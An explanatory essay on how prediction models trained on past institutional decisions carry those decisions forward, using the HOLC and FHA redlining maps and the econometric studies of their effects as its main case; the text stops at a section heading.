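# How models trained on historical outcomes lock in past institutional decisions

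## How a past decision enters a model's training data

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use statistical models to predict outcomes for individuals, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will return for trial. They fit these models to records of earlier cases, in which someone had already made a decision that partly affected the outcome. A high interest rate made a loan harder to repay, for example, and an applicant the bank turned away never had the chance to repay one. A model fitted to such records can carry those past decisions into its predictions. When the predictions guide new decisions, they also affect the records used to train the next model.

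More than 60 percent of Americans lived in jurisdictions that used risk scores in pretrial decisions, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the training data of such systems as a database of prior decisions and outcomes.

Developers usually train these models with supervised learning. They assemble many past cases, each with inputs (such as income, debts and address) and a label, the fact that the model should predict. An algorithm searches for the function that best reproduces the labels from the inputs, and the institution applies that function to new people whose labels are still unknown. A lender might approve everyone whose predicted probability of repayment exceeds some cut-off. The procedure works the same way however a label came about. If one borrower defaults after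 losing a job and another defaults after the bank set a very high interest rate, both get the same label.

### Three routes from decision to data

Suppose that in 1950 a postal clerk asks a bank for a $6,000 mortgage. His wages would cover the payments, but the house is in a neighbourhood that the bank redlines, meaning that it refuses or restricts credit there because of where the neighbourhood is or who lives in it. The bank's files later become training data. Here x stands for the inputs in his file, d for the bank's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and y for the outcome of the loan. The bank's treatment of him can affect a model in three ways.

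In the simplest case, the copied decision, the training label is itself a past decision. When a bank refuses a clerk a loan, it records "denied" in his file. A model trained on such labels estimates P(d = 1 | x), the probability that the old loan officers would have approved someone like him. That estimate can be very accurate and still contain no information about whether he would have repaid.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged, in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest, that until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could override its refinancing model with no written policy for exceptions. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances allegedly received different outcomes as underwriters made these decisions. Earnest then allegedly designed the model for its newer student loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate those earlier decisions.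 Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million without admitting any of them. The document is therefore evidence of what a regulator objects to, but the allegations remain untested.

The altered outcome is harder to spot. Suppose the bank does lend to the clerk, but at 7 percent because of his address, where a borrower elsewhere would pay 5. Over 20 years, his monthly payment rises from about $39.60 to $46.52. If that difference puts him in arrears, the file correctly records a default, so checking the data for errors will turn up nothing. Judging the neighbourhood fairly would require his outcome at 5 percent, which the file can't contain because the bank charged him 7.

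*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review, opens with a modern version of this example, in which a model predicts a default, the bank raises the rate, and the higher rate causes the default. It also describes the opposite case, in which a hospital model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, the staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. A changed outcome can therefore make a prediction look better or worse than it was. Lending decisions can change prices as well as defaults. If banks refuse credit to everyone who might buy the clerk's house, it sells for less, and the low price enters a valuation model's training data as if the house itself were worth less.

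Outcomes altered by past conditions also remain in the training data after those conditions end. Liu and colleagues borrow the phrase "zombie predictions" from Koepke and Robinson, who used it for risk scores that overestimate risk because they don't account for recent reforms, such as pretrial services that reduce rearrests. A mortgage model trained on loans made before a change in lending law would overestimate risk for the same reason if the old loan terms had caused some of the defaults.

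In the third route, the outcome is missing. The bank refuses the clerk a loan, so a lender who later uses the bank's files to predict repayment has no label for him and drops him from the data. The model then estimates P(y | x, d = 1), the probability of repayment among people the bank approved. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the paper that named this problem, illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant. The missing outcomes undermine testing as well as training. As D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

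The error can run in either direction. If the bank approved only the wealthiest applicants from the clerk's neighbourhood, those loans may have gone unusually well, and the model will rate the neighbourhood too favourably. In either case, the lender learns of a mistaken approval when the borrower defaults, but it has no record of whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small, extreme example in which every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten applicants have a feature with the value −1, and one in ten has the value +1. The lender scores each applicant as θ times that value, where θ lies between 0 and some maximum B, and approves any score of zero or more. If the lender could see everyone's repayment, the best fit would be θ = 0, which approves everybody. But a lender that starts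 with any θ above zero approves only the +1 group and sees all of them repay. When it refits the model, the largest permitted θ fits best, so it keeps refusing the other 90 percent and never collects the data that would show its mistake. Applicants do not change their behaviour in response to the model, so the missing outcomes alone cause the error. The example is artificial because its one-parameter model cannot represent everyone repaying. A real lender's model would have more room to correct the error, but the lender would still lack the outcomes of the people it refused.

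A refusal can enter the training data by two of these routes, depending on what the lender chooses to predict. If the model predicts approval, the clerk's refusal is a label. If it predicts repayment, the data contain no outcome for him because he never received the loan. In both cases, the old decision affects new applicants through an input they share with people in the records. This can happen even if the model doesn't use race, and the shared input can be something other than an address. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, until September 2017 Earnest scored refinancing applicants partly on the average default rate of previous borrowers from the institution they had attended, which was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

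### Redlining and the four security grades

The American case mainly involves two federal agencies. Congress set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to take over the mortgages of homeowners who were about to lose their houses. By June 1936 it had refinanced more than a million loans. Its agents also surveyed cities with the help of local brokers and lenders, and by the end of the decade they had produced "residential security maps" of 239 of them, too late to guide the HOLC's own lending.

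The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured mortgages from private lenders. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023), FHA staff concluded from the start that no loan was economically sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might move in. The FHA's 1938 manual warned against "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". By 1949 the agency was insuring more than a third of new residential construction. It had its own maps, and historians dispute how much it or private lenders relied on the HOLC's. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 affirmed that banks must help meet credit needs in the low- and moderate-income communities where they operate.

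Each neighbourhood on the HOLC's maps has one of four security grades. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the wording of the forms that the agents filled in, and *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* (Hynsjö and Perdoni, 2024) matches the maps to the addresses of 38 million people in the 1930 census. The table combines the two sources; each population column adds up to 100 percent.

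| Grade | Colour | The HOLC's description | All residents | White residents | Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | New, well-planned sections, not yet fully built up; good lenders willing to make their maximum loans | 3.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| B | Blue | Completely developed, "still good"; loans 10 to 15 percent under the limit | 18.1% | 19.1% | 2.4% |
| C | Yellow | Age, obsolescence, "infiltration of a lower grade population" | 41.8% | 43.9% | 11.3% |
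| D | Red | The changes now taking place in C areas have already happened; some lenders refuse all loans | 36.6% | 33.3% | 85.5% |

In the mapped areas, 85.5 percent of Black residents lived in places that the HOLC would later grade D, compared with 36.6 percent of all residents. Black people still made up only about 15 percent of the population of D areas, because they were only about 6 percent of the mapped population. D areas were also poorer. Hynsjö and Perdoni put the home-ownership rate at 33 percent in D areas and 67 percent in A areas, and unemployment among men at 13 percent in D areas and 5 percent in A areas. All these figures are from the 1930 census, several years before the HOLC drew its maps, so they show which neighbourhoods received which grade but not how the grades affected them.

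The grades are also a good example of a copied decision. Hynsjö and Perdoni trained a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, to predict the HOLC's grade from 1930 census data. On block-sized cells that they had kept out of the training data, its prediction matched the HOLC's grade 91.3 percent of the time. The model predicted the appraisers' decisions well, but its accuracy doesn't measure lending risk, since the census data contained nothing about mortgages, interest rates or defaults.

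### Persistence, feedback loops and lock-in

It is easy to run together three claims about an old decision that need different evidence.

A decision's effect persists if it can still be measured after the decision has ceased to apply. Showing this requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which a long statistical series alone does not provide. In the census series *Share of African Americans in Home Owners Loan Corporation (HOLC) Neighborhood D*, by Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, the Black share of the population of D areas nearly doubled in the 1920s, before the HOLC drew its maps, from 7.5 percent to 14.6 percent. It then rose to 45.6 percent by 1970, but the series cannot show how much of that later rise the maps caused. The HOLC mapped only cities of at least 40,000 people, so Hynsjö and Perdoni compared its D areas with neighbourhoods in smaller cities that, according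 to their model, would have received a D. They found that the grade lowered property values, that the loss lasted until the early 1980s, and that no effect is detectable today.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data on which it or a later model is trained. Proof of a loop therefore has two halves: the output changed the data, and somebody trained on the changed data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, are strict about the second half. If a higher interest rate causes a default but the lender never uses that default to train or check a model, the rate has had an effect and there is no loop. They add that loops can reduce a bias as well as perpetuate or reinforce it, so finding one does not settle which way it pushes. (The theory of performative prediction treats such cycles mathematically.)

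Lock-in is the strongest of the three claims. It means that an early decision created a state that the system itself keeps renewing, so the state does not fade without outside change. Duration alone does not show this. If 98 percent of a gap between two neighbourhoods carries over each year, about half of it remains after 34 years, even though nothing is renewing it and it will eventually vanish. Showing lock-in requires identifying what renews the state and giving some reason to think it would have persisted without outside intervention.

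Redlining shows how hard it is to establish lock-in. The Chicago Fed's *New Data on Thousands of U.S. Neighborhoods Shows Direct Impact of Redlining* (2022) summarises a study of narrow strips on either side of the HOLC's lines. Along the borders between B and C areas, a gap in the Black share of residents opened after the HOLC drew its maps, peaked at 8 percentage points in 1970 and then gradually declined. The decline rules out a permanent effect, but it began soon after Congress passed the Fair Housing Act. That timing is consistent with either a gap that would have faded anyway or one that sustained itself until the law disrupted it. The findings therefore support persistence but don't prove lock-in.

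### Did the assessment record a difference, create it, or both?

The main studies of the HOLC maps can seem to disagree about whether the maps caused differences between neighborhoods or recorded existing ones. Fishback and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly recorded existing differences. By their estimate, racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in D areas. The Chicago Fed brief attributes many of the poor outcomes that came later directly to redlining, and rejects the idea that the mapmakers had simply forecast them well.

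The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns how the grades came about and the other concerns their effects. An appraiser can describe a poor neighbourhood accurately and, by doing so, make it poorer. Fishback and colleagues also stress that the differences recorded on the maps resulted from decades of discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing, and that the pattern described in the maps "then motivated a continuation of these patterns".

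The answer matters to anyone training a model on later defaults. To the extent that a grade recorded a difference in risk, that difference would appear in the defaults even if nobody had ever acted on the grade. But the model will also attribute to the neighbourhood any difference that lenders created by acting on the grade. Most real cases will be a mixture, and the task is to estimate how much of the difference came from each source.

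Before estimating a past decision's effect, an investigator must establish who made it, when, and which lenders or agencies acted on it. The investigator can then estimate the effect by comparing places the decision touched with similar places it did not. The next step is to test whether a model's predictions reproduce the part of the record that the decision produced. If they do, the investigator describes the suspected loop mathematically to find the conditions under which the decision would renew itself, then measures whether those conditions hold in actual records. Choosing a remedy comes last because it depends on how the decision entered the data. If the label copies the decision, the remedy is a different label. If the decision altered the outcome, the remedy is to estimate what would have happened on other terms. If the outcome is missing, the remedy may require lending to some of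 the people whom the model would refuse.

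## Establishing which decision was made and who used it

The HOLC's maps can have changed where people got mortgages only if somebody who made or insured loans acted on them. An investigator therefore has to find the decision that lenders followed, which may not be the one with the best-preserved record.

The National Archives holds the HOLC's maps and survey files, and since 2016 the University of Richmond has offered the boundaries as digital files that researchers can lay over census data. Most of the FHA's neighbourhood ratings have vanished. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier works for the claim that the agency destroyed its redlining maps after a lawsuit in 1969. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) attributes the intense study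 of the HOLC's maps partly to their careful preservation.

### How the HOLC made its maps

When HOLC officials began the City Survey that produced the maps, in September 1935, the corporation had already made about 90 percent of the loans it would ever make. The officials wanted help with the loans they now held and with selling the roughly 200,000 houses whose borrowers would eventually default again. Their agents questioned thousands of mortgage lenders about loans, foreclosures and interest rates, but not about borrowers' race. A typical city report was 30 to 60 pages long. Two to five of those pages dealt with the quality of neighbourhoods, and the map was in an appendix.

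The agents relied on local real estate professionals, usually 4 to 12 per city, to help grade the neighbourhoods. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues report that 19 realtors helped inspect and describe 189 areas in Cleveland. A smaller group that included the president of the real estate board, two savings and loan officials, and the city's zoning engineer and planning commissioner then reviewed the whole map. From 1937, the reports included standard text describing the maps as "a fair and composite opinion of the best qualified local people".

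The agents considered the age and condition of the houses, transport and parks, and the residents' incomes, race and ethnic origin. Their form also had a space to record how available mortgage money was in the area. A low grade therefore partly reflected local lenders' existing refusal to lend, so scarce credit in a red area does not show whether the grade or the scarcity came first.

It also matters which map is used, because a city can have more than one. The archives hold two for Baltimore, one probably from October 1936 and one from May 1937, and the later one gives many neighbourhoods worse grades. Grades also worsened across three successive maps of Philadelphia.

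### Who saw the maps

The claim that the maps guided lenders goes back to the historian Kenneth Jackson, who came across them in the late 1970s. In a 1980 article and the 1985 book *Crabgrass Frontier*, Jackson suggested that the HOLC may have started redlining and that its maps and methods steered private lenders away from red areas. Jackson also thought that the FHA had adopted the HOLC's methods and perhaps the maps themselves. If so, the low grades helped cause the decline they predicted.

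In *Planning Spatial Obsolescence* (2023), the geographer Scott Markley shows that this claim rested on little evidence. Jackson had documents in which private mortgage lenders in Newark, New Jersey, seemed to refer to areas by HOLC codes such as "D-3", but he could write only that the FHA "probably" consulted the maps. Later authors dropped the "probably". Some even wrote that the HOLC had used the maps to ration its own loans, although Jackson had explained that the HOLC stopped lending before it drew them.

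Amy Hillier found in the archives that the HOLC had made only a few dozen copies of each city's map. Most never left the offices of its parent agency, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. The Board's staff had written up the interviews that the Newark remarks came from, so the codes may have been theirs. Hillier also found that the HOLC had made more than 60 percent of its Philadelphia loans in areas it later coloured red.

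Hillier (2003), in *Redlining and the Home Owners' Loan Corporation*, then used address-level mortgage records from Philadelphia to test whether areas with worse grades got less credit. The grades did not explain the differences in lending, except that interest rates were higher in red areas. This exception matters because, as Markley points out, some definitions of redlining include charging more as well as refusing to lend. But the map may not have caused the higher rates, since lenders had been wary of such areas before it existed.

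Researchers still disagree about how well the HOLC kept its maps secret. An official guide to its files states that "none of these maps have ever been given to private interests". In a letter to a HOLC official, one lender hoped to "borrow" a map while the official wasn't looking. Hillier took this as a sign that the HOLC had a rule against sharing, while Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, whose border study the previous section described, took it as a sign that maps got out. Brown (2023), in *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story*, adds a February 1938 notice in *The Architectural Forum*, which told readers that anyone with a good reason could see their town's map in Washington. The magazine also printed a map of Lima, Ohio, without naming the city. The official denial is therefore probably too strong, but historians have found little evidence that lenders used the maps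 to decide on loans.

Lenders could also have learned the method without seeing a map. Louis Woods argued this in 2012, in work that Markley summarises. In 1937 a joint committee brought together the Bank Board, the FHA, the American Institute of Real Estate Appraisers and three other organisations to coordinate how they valued property. The Board also sent a monthly journal to thousands of savings and loan associations, and once gave them instructions for making a map with the HOLC's four categories. Brown quotes the August 1936 issue, in which the Board wrote that "several hundred institutions" had begun to make and maintain security maps. The Board was advertising its own programme, so it may have overstated the number.

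Even a fraction of that number would change what a researcher should look for. A lender who drew a map by the HOLC's method could easily have put the line on a different street. Comparing houses on either side of the HOLC's line would then miss redlining a few blocks away.

### The FHA's rules and the loans it insured

The FHA had more power over new lending than the HOLC did. Lenders who wanted its insurance had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments than usual, so borrowers benefited considerably from its approval. Congress had told it to revive house-building and to insure only "economically sound" loans. Its officials justified their racial rules by reasoning that a house had to keep its value for as long as the insurance ran, and that a change in a neighbourhood's racial make-up threatened that value.

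They did not have to read the mandate this way. Savings and loan leaders held the same prejudices about race and property values, but their associations lent much more widely. The associations asked for a larger down payment or a shorter term where they saw more risk.

Because the FHA's loan records are gone, nobody had been able to compare its lending directly with the HOLC's, street by street. Fishback, Rose and colleagues did so using county land records, which list every mortgage on a property. They chose Baltimore, Peoria in Illinois and Greensboro in North Carolina because those records were online. They collected all 11,751 loans the HOLC made there from 1933 to 1936 and 4,334 loans the FHA insured between May 1935 and April 1940. They placed 97 to 98 percent of the loans on the HOLC's later maps and found 61 to 78 percent of the borrowers in the census, depending on the city and the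 agency.

| | Baltimore | Peoria | Greensboro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners living in D areas, 1940 | 23.4% | 29.8% | 18.6% |
| HOLC loans in D areas | 23.2% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| FHA-insured loans in D areas | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Black share of homeowners, 1930 | 4% | 1.5% | 22.9% |
| Black share of HOLC borrowers | about 10% | 1.3% | 21.5% |
| FHA-insured loans to Black borrowers (number found) | 25 | 0 | 1 |

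The HOLC lent in D areas roughly in proportion to the number of homeowners there, except in Peoria, where it lent somewhat less. The FHA almost never insured loans in D areas. In Greensboro, the HOLC lent $2,300 in January 1935 to a Black schoolteacher named Hazel, whose house stood in what would become a D area. In 1938 the FHA insured a $6,000 loan to an attorney building a house across town in a new subdivision, which, unlike Hazel's street, had sewers and deeds that restricted residents by race.

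Some of this gap arose because the FHA's task was to promote construction, and D areas were already built up, with little room for new houses. That can't explain the whole gap, because Black families rarely had access to the new subdivisions either. The few exceptions in Baltimore help show what rule the FHA was applying. Of its 25 Black borrowers there, 11 lived in Morgan Park, a small, well-off suburb that a Black college had developed for Black residents. Its deeds barred white occupants, and its streets did not connect to those of the white neighbourhood next door. Fishback, Rose and colleagues admit that they are speculating about the FHA's motives, and 11 loans is a small sample. But the pattern fits an FHA that objected to racial mixing and racial change, and occasionally insured Black borrowers where it expected neither.

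The dates rule out the HOLC's maps as the origin of the FHA's pattern. The FHA insured its first loans in the three cities in spring 1935. The HOLC finished its maps of Baltimore and Greensboro in May and June 1937, and of Peoria in October 1938. In Baltimore, the FHA had insured over 700 loans before the HOLC's first map of the city, and it insured about 400 more before the second map and thousands afterwards. The loans went to much the same places throughout, even where the HOLC had changed the grade between its two maps.

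It is harder to say whether the FHA used the maps at all once it had them. The HOLC gave it three or four copies sometime between 1937 and 1940. The share of FHA loans in D areas dipped in 1938 and 1939, but it was already so low that it had hardly any room to fall. C areas are a better test because they received about a quarter of the FHA's loans, and that share stayed roughly flat.

The FHA had more detailed information of its own. By the end of 1935, relief agencies had surveyed housing block by block in 152 cities. In January 1935 the FHA published a trial analysis of Peoria, about 200 pages long, with data on all 1,167 of the city's blocks. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues describe the procedure that followed in July, in which clerks marked every block where at least 10 percent of households were non-white. The clerks combined four or more such blocks in a row or cluster into a "non-white"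 area, then grouped the remaining blocks by average rent into areas of ten or more blocks. Baltimore had no block data until 1940, yet the FHA was just as restrictive there, perhaps because its staff used rents as a substitute.

Unlike the HOLC, the FHA wanted lenders to know its views. In June 1937 it invited them to consult its block maps at its local offices. A Baltimore lender had written that January that an FHA-insured mortgage on a block gave his firm "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". The FHA printed the letter in its own magazine and had an incentive to publish praise. Even so, the letter describes how a decision about insurance could affect loans that the FHA never insured, and it was written before the HOLC finished its second map of Baltimore.

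The two agencies had some contact with each other. Brown found FHA maps of Racine and Kenosha, Wisconsin, annotated in 1934, that already used red, yellow, blue and green. The HOLC's 1936 map of Seattle repeats their labels word for word, and the FHA's chief valuator in Seattle helped prepare it. If one agency borrowed from the other, it may have been the HOLC that borrowed from the FHA. But such help was uncommon. Fishback, Rose and colleagues checked the lists of experts in all the HOLC's city surveys and found FHA employees in only 12 cities.

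In Chicago, where a redrawn copy of the FHA's map survives, HOLC and the FHA gave the same rating to between 60 and 80 percent of the city. A HOLC grade is a fair guess at the FHA's rating, but the two differ often enough to matter when estimating the long-run effects of either agency's ratings.

### How much of the red shading came from race

The maps remain the fullest record of what appraisers thought, even if few lenders used them, so it is still worth knowing how far race determined the grades. The 4 to 20 percent estimate from Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues is narrower in scope than it may seem.

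The researchers began with the 1930 census, taken at least five years before the first map. Houses just inside a D area were already worth 9 percent less than houses just across the line in a C area, and the Black share of residents was about 5 percentage points higher. To see whether any line would have shown such gaps, the researchers moved the lines at random by up to 250 metres and measured the gaps again, repeating this 1,000 times. Fewer than 2 percent of these random maps produced gaps as large in house values or race. The HOLC's agents had evidently drawn their lines where neighbourhoods already differed.

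Had the agents also bent the lines to take in Black households, those households would cluster just inside the D areas. There is such a cluster, between about 40 and 100 metres from the line. The researchers turned it into a range with two calculations:

- **High end.** Move every line between C and D areas 100 metres into the D side. This takes 2,474 Black households out of the D areas, or 19.8 percent of those in the sample. It also takes out 37 percent of the white households, so it surely goes too far.
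- **Low end.** Fit a smooth curve to the Black share of residents as distance from the line grows, and move only the households above the curve. This takes out 392 Black households, or 2.8 percent. The paper's summary gives the low end as 4 percent.

Both calculations treat the grade of the wider neighbourhood as given, so they don't address the case of a Black family living half a mile inside a D area, whose whole neighbourhood may have got its grade because of race. To test that possibility, the researchers predicted each small district's chance of a D from rents, house prices, occupations and other data, excluding the share of Black residents. Among the D districts, those with larger Black populations looked worse on these measures than the others. One would expect the reverse if the agents had marked down sound neighbourhoods because Black people lived there.

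But race affected house prices. Suppose two identical houses would each sell for $5,000, except that buyers and lenders shun one because its neighbours are Black, and it sells for $4,000. A model that includes price will attribute that neighbourhood's worse grade to its lower prices. Markley makes this objection, drawing on the historian Todd Michney, and adds that the HOLC gave a D to all but six majority-Black neighbourhoods. A rule that Black neighbourhoods get a D would produce that result, but so would a rule based on poverty alone if nearly all Black neighbourhoods were poor. Telling the two rules apart would require a good number of prosperous Black neighbourhoods, which discrimination had kept rare.

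The agents may also have drawn the D areas wide to include white blocks that they expected Black families to move into, a possibility that Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues raise. In that case, the agents would have put extra white households into D areas for racial reasons, and neither calculation counts those households as evidence of bias. The 4 to 20 percent is best read as an estimate of how much agents adjusted their lines because of where Black households lived, in a housing market that discrimination had already shaped.

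### The maps as a measure of redlining

Markley divides writers on the maps into a "HOLC Culpable" camp, which holds that the maps did much to shape later segregation, and a "HOLC Skeptical" camp, which doubts that anyone used them for redlining. Markley considers several points settled, mostly in the sceptics' favour. The HOLC did not invent redlining or practise it in its refinancing, private lenders had no ready access to its maps, and the FHA did not use them to run its insurance programme. But Markley also thinks the sceptics offer little beyond correcting these claims, and that the maps are worth studying as a record of how the real estate industry connected race with value, regardless of who consulted them.

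Many researchers have used the maps differently. Once the boundaries were online, studies linked the grades to heat, tree cover, broadband, tobacco shops, oil wells and a long list of illnesses. In April 2025 Swope, Markley, Whittaker and Hillier criticised this work in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Writing about the article for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Hillier complains that the maps became the standard way to measure structural racism because they were digitised and free. The four researchers ask others to make clear that the maps had limited direct effects, and to give more attention to zoning, evictions, urban renewal, the profit motive and blockbusting, in which estate agents frightened white owners into selling. *Shifting the Redlining Paradigm*, a 2023 article, is blunter and calls the focus on the maps "misplaced" in its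 abstract.

A grade may still predict present-day poverty or illness very well because it sums up a neighbourhood's condition in the 1930s, but it is a mistake to read that correlation as the effect of the HOLC's decision.

The FHA also kept revising its assessments as cities changed. Brown cites a 1953 FHA analysis of Baltimore that was still tracking the "movement of Negroes" into white districts. By the 1950s, the FHA and the Veterans Administration together insured about half of the outstanding mortgages on small residential properties. A gap between neighbourhoods that widened in those years may therefore reflect a series of new decisions rather than the persistence of an old one.

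### A checklist for any historical record

Before estimating an effect, an investigator should be able to answer five questions, or say which of them the evidence leaves open.

1. **Who decided?** Look for the person or office whose approval changed what happened to the applicant. In a bank, that could be a branch manager whose notes are lost, even if the head office's risk ratings survive in full.
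2. **On what information?** Collect the forms, data and instructions that existed on the day of the decision, and check the date of each version. If the information included earlier decisions by others, trace those too.
3. **Who saw the result, and when?** Distribution lists, letters and later documents that quote a rating are good evidence. A rating cannot have influenced a loan that came before it. If a method circulated more widely than the ratings did, treat the two separately.
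4. **Which files were destroyed?** Find out who destroyed them and why, then look for copies in other hands, such as a court, a county office or the other party to the contract. Silence in the surviving files means little if the relevant ones are missing.
5. **What other policies ran alongside?** List those that affected the same people or followed the same boundaries, with their dates. For American neighbourhoods the list would include racial covenants, which courts enforced until 1948, as well as the siting of public housing and the routes of highways.

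## Estimating whether the decision changed later outcomes

A neighbourhood that the HOLC graded D in 1937 and was poor in 1970 might have become poor even without the grade. To estimate the grade's effect, a researcher needs to compare the neighbourhood with a similar area that didn't receive a D. Most studies of redlining look for one a few streets away, across the boundary the HOLC drew.

### Comparing the two sides of a line

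Economists call this a boundary design. Families who live a few blocks apart share a job market, bus routes and shops, so these can't explain why one side of a line does worse than the other. But the HOLC's agents drew the lines where neighbourhoods already differed, so the average difference across them in 1960 partly reflects differences that are older than the map. If the lines had been placed at random, it would be a fair estimate of the effect of a lower grade.

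Suppose an agency drew a line in 1935 between a C area and a D area. The table gives invented homeownership rates for households near the line.

| Year | C side | D side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
| 1960 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The gap was 10 points in 1960, but 4 of those points were there before the line, which the 1960 figures alone would not show. Subtracting those 4 points leaves a difference-in-differences estimate of 6 points. The subtraction removes anything that held the D side back by the same amount in both years, such as smaller plots. It shows that the gap grew by 6 points, but not that the line caused the growth. If the gap was zero in 1910 and 2 points in 1920, it was widening by 2 points a decade. At that rate it would have reached 10 points by 1960 anyway, and the line had no effect. If such gaps normally closed within 30 years, the line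 caused all 10 points.

The estimate can also count the same households twice. Suppose that, because of the line, three in every hundred households own a home on the C side instead of the D side. Ownership rises by 3 points on the C side and falls by 3 on the D side, so the gap widens by 6 points even though the city has the same number of homeowners.

Written as a regression, the comparison is

y(g, b, t) = α(b) + γ(t) + λL(g) + β(t)L(g) + ε(g, b, t)

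Here y is the outcome, such as the home-ownership rate, in strip g beside boundary b in year t. L is 1 for the strip on the lower-graded side and 0 for the other. α(b) is a separate constant for each boundary, so the regression compares each strip only with the one facing it. γ(t) accounts for whatever affected both sides in year t, and ε is the remaining error. λ is the gap in 1930, and β(t) is the change in the gap between 1930 and year t. In the example, λ is −4 and β(1960) is −6.

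β(t) measures the effect of the grade only if the gap would otherwise have stayed at λ. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, because it means that the two sides would have risen or fallen together. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, checked it against censuses from before the maps, and it failed. At the lines between C and D areas, the gap in the Black share of residents had already grown from 2.6 percentage points in 1910 to 6.2 in 1930.

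### Lines that the HOLC could have drawn but didn't

Their study is the most thorough use of the boundary design on the HOLC's maps. They laid digital maps of 149 cities over census records from 1910 to 2010 and compared the quarter-mile strips on either side of each line. To estimate how the gaps would have developed without a map, they looked for places with similar gaps where the HOLC had drawn no line. For example, a large D area might contain a pocket of streets that deserved a C but was too small for the agents to mark off.

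They found such places by laying a half-mile grid over each city and keeping the grid lines that did not overlap with the HOLC's. For each HOLC line and each remaining grid line, they calculated the gaps between its two sides in 1910, 1920 and 1930 in race, immigration, population density, home ownership, mortgages, house values and rents, as far as each census recorded them. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from these gaps, the probability p that a line was one of the HOLC's.

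The researchers gave each grid line a weight of p/(1 − p). A grid line with p = 0.8, which closely resembles a real HOLC line, has a weight of 4, and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. After this weighting, the gap in the Black share rose by 3.0 points at the grid lines between 1920 and 1930, compared with 3.3 points at the HOLC's lines. The researchers then subtracted the later change in the gap at the grid lines from the later change at the HOLC's lines.

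The table shows their results for the lines between C and D areas. Each figure is the Black share of residents on the D side minus the share on the C side, in percentage points.

| Year | Gap at HOLC lines | Gap at weighted grid lines | Estimated effect | Gap at low-propensity HOLC lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 2.5 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1920 | 2.9 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1930 | 6.2 | 5.3 | (base year) | 0.7 |
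| 1940 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 1970 | 11.3 | −0.7 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 1990 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The estimated effect peaks at 11.1 points in 1970 and then shrinks. By 2000, it is too small relative to its margin of error to distinguish from zero.

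More than half of the 1970 estimate comes from the grid lines, where the gap shrank by 6.0 points between 1930 and 1970, while the gap at the HOLC's lines grew by 5.1. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the gaps at the HOLC's lines would otherwise have closed too. There is some reason to doubt this, because the weighting favours grid lines that had a gap in 1930. Some of those gaps may have been temporary, whereas the HOLC's agents were looking for lasting divisions between neighbourhoods.

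The census data also change in 1950, just as the grid-line gap nearly disappears. The researchers had individual addresses up to 1940, but only census tract averages for 1950 to 1980. Tracts are much larger than the strips, so their averages can hide a difference between strips. When the researchers used tracts for every year, the gaps from 1950 to 1980 were still well above the earlier ones. This check addresses the change in the data, but not the possibility that the grid-line gaps were temporary.

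### Lines with almost no difference across them

The last column of the table does not use the grid lines. An agent who had marked out the north of a red area still had to close the shape, and might have picked a convenient main street several blocks from where the neighbourhood changed. To look for such lines, Aaronson and colleagues took the half of the HOLC's lines with the lowest predicted probability p, which they call low-propensity borders. Of these, 567 were between C and D areas.

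Before the maps, the Black share was nearly the same on both sides of these lines. By 1970 it was 9.1 percentage points higher on the D side. Because there was almost no earlier gap, this estimate doesn't depend on guessing whether one would have closed, which makes it more convincing than the weighted comparison. The two methods give similar estimates from 1970 onwards.

The agents may still have known something that the census did not record, such as which streets were falling into disrepair. Aaronson and colleagues tested part of this using the HOLC's own notes on the age, condition and materials of houses, which they had for a small sample of neighbourhoods. Adding these notes did not help predict where the lines ran, and the estimates were similar but noisier. An agent who correctly anticipated how the city would change could still have drawn a line that looked arbitrary in 1930 but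 proved accurate by 1970.

### Housing, and the lines between B and C areas

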